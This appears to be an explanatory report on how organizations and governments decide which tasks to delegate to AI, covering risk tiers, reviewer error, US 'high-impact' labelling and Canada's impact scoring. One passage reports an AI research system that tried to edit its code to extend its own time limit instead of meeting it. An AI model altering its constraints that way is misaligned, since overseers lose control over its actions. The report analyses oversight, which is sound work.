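# How organizations decide which tasks are safe to delegate to AI systems

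## What an organization has to judge before it delegates a task

Delegating to an AI system means giving it all or part of a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. A bank may delegate the first reading of loan applications, a hospital the first look at a scan, and a city office the sorting of complaints. The organization first has to judge how often the system will be wrong at the task, how serious the errors would be, and whether anyone would notice them in time to act. Companies, hospitals and public agencies mostly use risk tiers, pilots and human review to make that judgment.

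A risk tier is a category that an organization assigns to a use of AI, and it determines which safeguards are required. An office might let any employee summarize meeting notes with a chatbot but require a legal review and a named manager for a tool that ranks job applicants. A pilot is a limited live trial before the decision on wider use. A library could let an AI system answer the phone at one branch for a month and have staff listen to the recordings before the other branches get it. Human review means a person checks the system's output, as when a customer-service clerk reads a refund email the AI has drafted before sending it.

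In practice these devices depend on each other, and especially on review. A tier is often little more than a rule about how much checking a use needs, and what a pilot reveals depends on the people who look for mistakes in it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, describes review as the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes settings. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems of AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps, using other software as they go). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports their finding that 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

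### Four features of the task

Most schemes for sorting tasks use some version of four criteria: how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how easily someone can check the output, and how well the system has performed on that exact task.

Consequence and reversibility are separate properties of a task, though they are easy to confuse. A wrong price on a website may cost a shop thousands of dollars, yet someone can correct it in a minute. A tactless sentence in an email to one customer does little harm, but nobody can unsend it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list the two properties separately among eleven characteristics of a task in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind. They classify drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email and deleting the database as irreversible. They want stricter limits on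 authority and liability for irreversible tasks.

An organization can also change how reversible a task is. If the AI drafts and a clerk sends, the office makes an irreversible task reversible and keeps most of the time saved. IMDA, the government agency that developed Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, ties an agent's risk to the scope of its possible actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy, and suggests that organizations limit that scope early on. Organizations therefore more often decide which parts of a task to delegate than whether to delegate the whole task.

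People argue most about how easily someone can check the output. A program can verify a formal mathematical proof no matter who wrote it. Tomašev and colleagues put open-ended research at the opposite extreme, because checking it takes expensive expert labor. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that the output of general-purpose AI is harder to check than that of a narrow tool. A narrow tool gives a score of measured accuracy on a well-defined task, and the officer using it only has to decide whether the score makes sense in the wider context. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so a real check means redoing much of that analysis, which eliminates the promised saving.

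That argument seems right for an intelligence summary drawn from thousands of documents, but too strong for a lot of other work. Bara (2026) points out in *HAIF* that a developer who could not write an optimal sorting algorithm can still verify that one sorts correctly. The important factor is how much less effort it takes to check the work than to do it, which varies from task to task.

Checking the final output may also not be enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the company Sakana AI's 2024 test of its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the finished result would have had no reason to object.

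A system's record on the exact task matters because its general ability is a poor guide to how much supervision it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review on 39.2% of the work and the other on 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy scores would have missed that one system needed about a third more review.

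### A proposed matrix

Bara's Human–AI Integration Framework (HAIF) combines these features in a single table. Bara, who works on project management, has not tested the proposal in the field and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. He complains that teams now improvise answers to these questions, and the table at least makes the steps explicit enough to criticize.

A team rates each task on four factors. Structuredness is how well the team can define the inputs and the expected result. Verifiability is how feasible it is to check the result. Consequence runs from low (an internal error that someone can correct) to high (legal, financial, safety or reputational harm), and it includes reversibility, which has no separate rating. Demonstrated capability is the quality the team has observed on this type of task, rated as unproven, emerging, established or mature. A system that has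 never done the task starts at unproven, however well it does other tasks.

The ratings place each task in one of four tiers. In Tier 1, a person does the work with the AI's help. In Tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. In Tier 3, people check only a sample, after the fact. In Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and run periodic audits. Some tasks are not open to AI at all.

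| Task, and the AI's record on it | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well structured, easy to check, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well structured, easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well structured, moderately easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderately structured and checkable, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
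| Moderately structured and checkable, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly structured or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven record | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

Bara deliberately makes it harder to promote a task to a higher tier than to demote it, because organizations under pressure to deliver will push tasks into higher tiers anyway. The paper recommends at least three work cycles without a critical error before a task moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight before Tier 4, with an error rate below the threshold throughout. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without asking permission.

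The right-hand column has two odd effects. High-consequence tasks never move beyond Tier 2, so their safety always depends on a person reading every output, however good the system's record becomes. And a system with an unproven record may not do high-consequence work at all, although its record can only improve through use. Bara does not say how such a system would get started. One option would be a silent trial, in which the system runs on real cases and staff record its output without using it.

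Even the invented six-person software team in Bara's own example departs from the matrix. The team lets AI assist with a script that moves live data, though it rates the consequence as high and the AI's record as emerging. The matrix's only row for an emerging record rules out AI for such a task. Real teams would presumably apply the ratings at least as loosely.

### Where organizations put the reviewer

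*Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026), a small study from the information-systems conference AMCIS, examined how eight organizations in regulated and unregulated sectors had put human oversight of generative AI into practice. It found three recurring arrangements. In "AI Recommendation", the end user verifies what the system produces. In "AI-Supported Work", people do the core of the job and the AI contributes between set checkpoints. In "AI-Led Workflows", the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle the exceptions.

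Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the arrangement that organizations consider workable for it. They conclude that a single oversight rule for all tasks fails, and that a mismatch between task and arrangement produces its own typical failures. This is useful evidence about practice but weaker evidence about safety, because an arrangement can seem workable to the people who run it while errors go unnoticed.

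An organization can keep a human in the loop, where the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it, or on the loop, where the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to loosen that requirement. One, from the energy industry, said that as confidence grows "we can see how we can incrementally release the human".

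That kind of confidence usually comes from reviewers having found few errors, which is reassuring only if they were able to find them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. In one of its examples, an AI tool marks possible bleeding on a head scan. The radiologist has the scan itself to compare with the marks, the training to read it, and the power to decide differently. Without the scan, or with only ten seconds per case, the same radiologist would offer much less protection, despite having the same formal authority.

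### Why capable reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss things in predictable ways, even when they have good information. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes the classic experiment, in which eighty students worked on a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

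The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave bad advice that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

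The students did not trust the aid very much. They guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so naive trust seems an unlikely explanation for this result. The aid did help overall, as students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But it made them worse at the events where it failed, which is a problem for an organization that counts on people to catch the machine's failures.

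Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related test in which trained pilots did no better than students working for course credit. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would accompany a real engine fire. When a false fire message appeared in the simulator, nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards they said that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

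The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, has a different cause. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, recount the founding experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the displays, but 30% when targets appeared in only 1%. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to say that a target is there.

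The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during routine work than in a session where half of the scans showed cancer.

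Adding reviewers helps less than an organization might hope. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who label examples for AI systems. In one condition, where 10% of cases contained a target, the average person missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more people's judgments did not reduce the misses. When each reviewer is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote will tend to miss it too.

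Slowing people down has not cured the low-prevalence effect either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which mixing in extra trials with known targets did reduce it, though this mainly helped people find targets that looked like the known ones.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that involve looking at images and instruments. Checking a contract or code for mistakes is a different activity, and the effect there could well be larger or smaller. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because organizations tend to delegate a task only once the AI is good at it and its errors are rare. Passi and Singh argue on similar grounds that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

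### What an approval rate hides

An invented example shows how much of this an organization could miss. An AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer approves or rejects each output. We assume for now that the reviewer never rejects a correct one. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches.

| Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors let through | Outputs approved |
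|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 984 of 1,000 (98.4%) |
| 15% | 3 | 17 | 997 of 1,000 (99.7%) |

The weaker reviewer lets through more than four times as many errors, but the two approval rates differ by only 1.3 percentage points. The approval rate equals one minus the product of the error rate and the detection rate. With an error rate of 2%, it can therefore range only from 98%, for a reviewer who catches every error, to 100%, for a reviewer who reads nothing.

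A manager who sees only the log is even worse off, because the manager does not know the true error rate. A flawless reviewer would also approve 99.7% of outputs if the AI had made just three mistakes. False alarms can erase even the small gap in approval rates. A reviewer who catches three errors and wrongly rejects 13 good outputs approves 98.4%, the same as the careful reviewer. Similarly, when a programmer approves nearly every command that a coding agent proposes, a manager cannot tell from the approval rate whether the programmer is missing errors or the agent is making few.

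Under a tiered scheme like Bara's, a system gets more freedom when its observed error rate is low. The careful reviewer in the example finds errors in 1.6% of cases and the careless one in 0.3%, so careless review moves the AI sooner to a tier with less review.

A more accurate system does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past review. Suppose an upgrade halves the errors from 20 to 10 in 1,000, but the careful reviewer, now finding fewer of them, catches 60% instead of 80%. Four errors in 1,000 still get through.

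So the organization has to measure the detection rate directly, using cases where it already knows the right answer. If it planted 20 known errors among the cases, the good reviewer would catch about 16 and the bad one about 3. Rechecking a few approved outputs isn't enough to tell the two apart. In a random 100 of them, a perfect second reader would find on average 0.4 errors left by the good reviewer and 1.7 left by the bad one, which is too small a difference to judge either reviewer.

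## US federal agencies and the "high-impact" label

US federal agencies label some of their uses of AI "high-impact", and only those uses must go through testing, monitoring and several other safeguards. Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set this rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum dated April 3, 2025 and usually called M-25-21. Most of the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also gave them a year to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop using the AI.

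### The "principal basis" test

A federal agency's use of AI is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision that has a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition covers privacy, civil liberties, health and critical infrastructure, as well as access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. A tool that diagnoses veterans would normally qualify, but one that summarizes staff meetings would not. The label depends on the decision's consequences and how much the decision relies on the AI, not on how easily anyone can check or undo the output or how well the system has performed so far.

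Vought also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, robots that could injure people, facial recognition by police, risk assessments of immigrants, detection of fraud against government programs, and decisions to hire, promote or fire federal staff. But the presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official can avoid both the presumption and the label by arguing that a tool isn't a principal basis.

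Each agency applies the label to its own systems. To exempt a use that is presumed to be high-impact, an official writes an explanation to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the exemption at any time. OMB can ask to see the explanation, and the agency must publish a summary. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the exemption, and the chief AI officer is responsible for promoting AI as well as overseeing its use. US officials have to interpret the label's definition, while Canadian departments use a scored questionnaire for a similar purpose.

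Vought writes that a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. He adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in an area where uses are presumed high-impact without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Most of the later disputes are about how to reconcile these two statements.

### What the label requires

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use:

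1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code can send the system test cases and examine the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
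3. Monitor the system after deployment for harm and for changes in its performance.
4. Train the people who operate it, and assess them periodically.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the damage from an error.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

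None of these sets a maximum error rate, and Vought does not ask agencies to test operators with planted errors.

An agency can lawfully run a high-impact system without all seven practices in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after a written risk assessment if following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Otherwise, the agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

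Much of this dates from the Biden administration. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, already required impact assessments, testing, monitoring and appeals, and allowed waivers on the same two grounds. It also used the phrase "principal basis", and a Just Security analysis criticized the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for interpreting that standard narrowly. Vought merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels into one. He dropped the duties to notify people of adverse decisions, to offer an opt-out, and to test for performance differences between demographic groups. The 2025 training requirement also omits the 2024 version's reference to combating automation bias.

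### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop, counts about 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, of which 12% were labelled high-impact. In 2024, about 16% had one of the two older labels. The number of labelled uses still rose by roughly a quarter because the total grew, so the smaller share is not in itself evidence of a retreat from safeguards. NASA's entries, mostly research projects, rose from 18 to 425, and without NASA the 2025 share would be nearly 14%.

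The share of AI uses labelled high-impact varies widely between departments. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* gives 59% for Veterans Affairs, 36% for Justice and 23% for Homeland Security. Health and Human Services (HHS) labelled two of its nearly 450 uses. Different missions would explain some of this variation, but it is surprising that a health department ranks lowest when the label's criteria include health and safety. Agencies report their own figures, and some offices are unsure what to report, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

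The one-year grace period ended on April 3, 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
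| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards; its inventory showed monitoring in progress and the independent review not completed |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
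| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records-management system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use; its inventory gave no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
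| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update and did not answer |

Veterans Affairs did the most to document its uses, which included tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four systems, perhaps because they weren't ready by the deadline, or perhaps only because their paperwork was late and a withdrawn system no longer needs any. A completed field shows that an official reported a test or a monitoring plan, but not how often the AI was wrong.

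The duty to stop seems to have been weak in practice. Read literally, M-25-21 required the EPA to discontinue its unfinished high-impact use, but the agency told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its systems and would take any corrective action needed.

FedScoop described only one waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from document searches. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review, although it also classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant the review was not mandatory. Waivers are probably rare because removing the high-impact label is easier. A waiver needs a risk assessment, a report to OMB and annual renewal, and it leaves the other practices in force, whereas removing the label takes one written explanation and ends all seven duties.

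### Homeland Security's changing labels

DHS exempts some AI uses from the high-impact label, and these exemptions are difficult to judge from outside. In December 2024, DHS (2024) counted 39 uses that affected rights or safety, and another 27 that fell into categories presumed to have such impacts but that it judged did not meet the definition. By January 2026, it had 51 high-impact uses and 46 exempted ones, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Exemptions grew by 70% over that period, while labelled uses grew by 31%.

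One of the exempted tools is ELITE, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records. DHS argues that ELITE only produces addresses, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision with a significant effect. Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints, was labeled high-impact. ICE had used the app since May 2025, but in January 2026 the app still had no completed impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process.

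DHS published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards. The department had also removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published. It did explain why it downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, saying that officers used the system as an advanced search function.

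ICE moved a license-plate tool back to "pilot" and erased its safeguard fields, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt only when they are limited in scale and duration, and the inventory contains no justification for the change. The department did raise one airport-screening tool to high-impact. ICE also retired two high-impact tools, one that screened job applicants' résumés and another, in use since 2019, that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. The inventory does not record whether either tool was unreliable.

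The entries that DHS did complete give little detail. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the Mobile Fortify entry reports "sufficient monitoring protocols" but no monitoring results or accuracy figure. In the same entry, ICE states that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which another DHS agency operates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, so a department can satisfy the reporting rules without disclosing whether a system works. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) criticized DHS and ICE in October for failing to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

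Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a directive in force since September lets the DHS chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21 should still apply. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, points out that the directive provides for no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date.

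### When review takes a use out of the tier

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, made the most careful attempt to explain "principal basis". Its memo of August 27, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), concludes that several common uses are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, summarizing applications against the job's requirements, checking files before an offer and analyzing completed hiring. Kupor, who directs OPM, calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what in fact justifies the decision.

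An AI tool that finds and summarizes the lines in a résumé that bear on a job's minimum requirements is generally not high-impact if an official then reads the résumé and bases the decision on it. If officials in practice approve the summaries without reading the résumés, Kupor says the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. AI-generated scores also need the label when the official who certifies them cannot trace how the AI arrived at them.

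This seems the right way to interpret M-25-21, because it makes rubber-stamping a reason for more safeguards. But it is hard to apply, because the classification depends on how people behave once they have the tool. Kupor asks for sampling and quality checks on résumé screening, and his model wording commits an agency to revisit its decision if an audit finds that review isn't working, but he sets no standard for the audit. An agency that believes its reviewers are careful can skip the operator assessments and monitoring required for high-impact AI, which might show that they aren't.

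The exemption also conflicts with the memo's purpose, which is to speed up hiring. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, complains that hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. The exemption assumes that an official reads every application in full, which saves less time than relying on the summaries. Highlighted passages could still speed up a genuine check, but the agencies that save the most time may have the weakest claim to the exemption.

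The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported in September that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI uses and had not convened its AI governance board (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency was nevertheless running a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and had left the pilot out of its AI inventory.

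The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Fraud detection in government services is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and SBA (2026) had announced in July that the Palantir work would support criminal enforcement. The managers could have argued that investigators make the real decisions, or that a certified pilot is exempt, but either argument needs a written record. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

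### Fewer people to do the reviewing

Exemptions based on human review depend on agencies having enough reviewers. Federal agencies lost thousands of workers in 2025, and some now use AI to make up for the losses. HHS, for example, receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children released from its care. Its AI tool is meant to reduce the backlog, which HHS attributed partly to a staff shortage.

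Staff cuts can leave reviewers too little time to read reports properly. If a hypothetical office receives 300 reports a day and each takes ten minutes to read properly, it needs 50 hours of reading, or about seven people working seven hours each. With four people, the time per report falls to 5.6 minutes, although the office still formally has a human in the loop.

*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an October speech by Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture. Rojas said the government no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop, and that AI tools will have to do the work and report back. He would allow this only for agents with minimal privileges, on well-analyzed networks under continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported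 keeping humans in the loop.

Rojas is describing a move to a human on the loop. His conditions would limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent could do to a computer network, but they would do little to reveal that an agent had wrongly rejected a farmer's application. M-25-21 allows this where the oversight suits the task. But if nobody reviews individual outputs, an agency can no longer claim that a person's independent judgment is the basis for each decision. Staff cuts should therefore push some uses into the high-impact tier. One official's remarks don't show how far review has deteriorated, and the inventories contain no figures on reviewers' workloads or the share of errors they catch.

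### Correction or escape

There are two ways to interpret the removal of labels. Agencies may be correcting earlier caution, or they may be escaping the safeguards.

Starr argues that agencies were correcting their labels, because they had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, which the rules never required. Safeguards also take up staff time that an agency might better spend on riskier systems. Energy's two Copilot tools fit this account fairly well, since Copilot is a general office assistant and most uses of it affect nobody's rights. EPA's records system may fit too. The total number of high-impact uses also grew, which would be unexpected if agencies were mainly trying to escape the safeguards.

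The argument that agencies are escaping the "high-impact" label is strongest at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS has removed the label from tools it had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, including a planned system to "do the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, criticizes the exemption for surveillance towers on the border. DHS defends the exemption by saying that the AI only alerts agents to what it detects. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. She overstates when she writes that DHS has declined to label its immigration enforcement tools, because Mobile Fortify has the label. But she seems right about the towers,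 because an agent can check an alert on arrival, while nobody checks the places where the AI raised no alert.

The timing of the changes is poor evidence for either view, because a deadline could prompt an agency either to review its labels honestly or to drop them to avoid the requirements. The deletion of safeguard records at DHS points more strongly to evasion, because an agency that had simply corrected a mistake would have little reason to remove evidence of completed work.

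Better evidence would first show whether the task changed along with the label. In 2024, the HHS tool for child-safety reports was supposed to recommend which reports staff should read first. A similar entry in the 2025 inventory lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The lower label may be justified if HHS dropped the ranking, but if staff still read the reports in an order the AI suggests, HHS has changed only the tool's description.

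An agency could also test whether the AI is a principal basis for decisions by giving officials the same past cases with and without its output and counting how often their decisions differ. For ELITE, ICE could run an exercise that plants wrong addresses among the leads and count how many the officers catch before anyone would act on them. If officers caught nearly all of them, the result would support the department's claim that their review is a real check. If they missed most, ELITE would need the high-impact label even under OPM's reading of the test.

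## Canada's impact score and the EU's high-risk list

Canadian federal departments assign risk tiers by adding up points, and the European Union uses a list written into law. Both methods leave less to officials' interpretation than the American "principal basis" test. A Canadian department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines which of four levels its system falls into. A person must make the final decision at the top two levels. Under the EU's AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because legislators put that use on the list, and people must be able to oversee every high-risk system.

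Canada also rules out American agencies' argument that a tool needs fewer safeguards because an official reviews its output. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the rules to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer has the final word. Human review may affect a system's score, but it doesn't exempt the system from the rules.

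### How points become a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments, and its directive on automated decisions has been in effect since 2019. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that currently has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to control that risk. A department completes it when design work begins and again before the system goes live, and then publishes the final result. Each answer carries a fixed number of points.

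| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, clients, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it, who is accountable) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether anyone can explain it, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (the kind of decision it makes or supports) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (effects on rights, health and income; reversibility; duration) | 20 | 52 |
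| Data (personal information, security, sources) | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total is the raw impact score. The mitigation questions are scored separately, with a maximum of 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of those points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the consequences of each level, described here as they stood in April 2024.

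| Level | Score | Final decision | Approval needed | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | None | At least one expert |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person | The department's deputy head | At least two experts |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | At least two experts |

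Levels III and IV also require specific points during the process at which a person can intervene, so a signature at the end should not be enough. The directive covers only systems in production, not those in test environments.

Oddly, the weights allow data questions to add more points than questions about the system's effect on people. A system that scored the maximum on the decision question and on all 20 impact questions would have 60 of the 169 points, or 36%, which is Level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other areas before a person had to make the final decision. A system that makes grave decisions about people will probably get many of those points, because it will use personal information from several sources. But the score combines the seriousness of an error with many other factors, whereas Bara's matrix gives high consequences a separate column.

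### Scoring a pay assistant

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) has a large backlog of pay cases caused by problems with Phoenix, the government's pay system. It designed an AI assistant for the compensation agents who work through these cases. The assistant collects the facts of a case, compares them with the pay rules and recommends what to do, and the agent then decides. For example, the assistant might flag that an employee's recorded salary does not match the collective agreement.

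PSPC first released its assessment in April 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The assessment used an earlier questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat capped at 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The points below come from the second version of PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*.

| Area | Answers that earned points | Points |
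|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny or litigation (3), vulnerable clients (3), new policy authority (2) | 8 |
| Algorithm | Not secret and not hard to explain | 0 |
| Decision and impact | Judgment or discretion needed (4), partial automation (2), effects "likely reversible" (2), moderate effect on well-being (2), five answers worth 1 each | 15 |
| Data | Personal information (4), several sources (4), connected devices (4), links to other systems (4), images and videos (4), other answers (11) | 31 |
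| Raw impact score | | 54 |

The system's raw score was 54 out of 126, or 43%, which put it at Level II. PSPC earned 38 mitigation points: 2 for consultations, 10 for data quality, 22 for procedural fairness and 4 for privacy. That was 83% of the maximum, which qualified the system for a 15% deduction from its raw score. The deduction lowered the score to 45.9, rounded to 46, or 37%, which is still Level II.

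Some of the answers are hard to defend. PSPC rated the effect on people's health and well-being as moderate, but its explanation concerns the agents, who would have less repetitive work and more job satisfaction, and does not mention the employees whose pay might be wrong. The department expected little or no effect on anyone's economic interests, citing possible cost savings, although the project deals with people's pay. It also earned a mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no connection to the internet or any other system, although it had earlier reported that the assistant takes data from connected devices and interfaces with other IT systems.

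Correcting these answers would probably not have changed the level, because PSPC would have needed about ten more risk points to reach Level III even without the deduction. The errors matter more because they suggest that nobody read the form closely.

PSPC reports that the assistant cut the time agents spend on a case by an average of 22%. It gives no figure for how often the recommendations are wrong, and none of the scored questions required one. The department says that agents can check and amend the assistant's analysis, and that the pay process already includes later verifications. The directive would let a Level II system decide alone, so keeping agents in control of each case is the department's own choice. These safeguards are sensible if agents use them, but the assessment would not show whether agents were catching bad recommendations or approving them to get through the backlog.

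### How mitigation can lower the level

The 15% deduction made no difference to the pay assistant, but it can determine whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose a department automates part of a disability benefit and scores 95 raw points on the current questionnaire, which is 56%, or Level III. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points, the department falls just short of the 80% needed for the deduction, and the system stays at Level III. With 62, the deduction lowers the score to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. A person then no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

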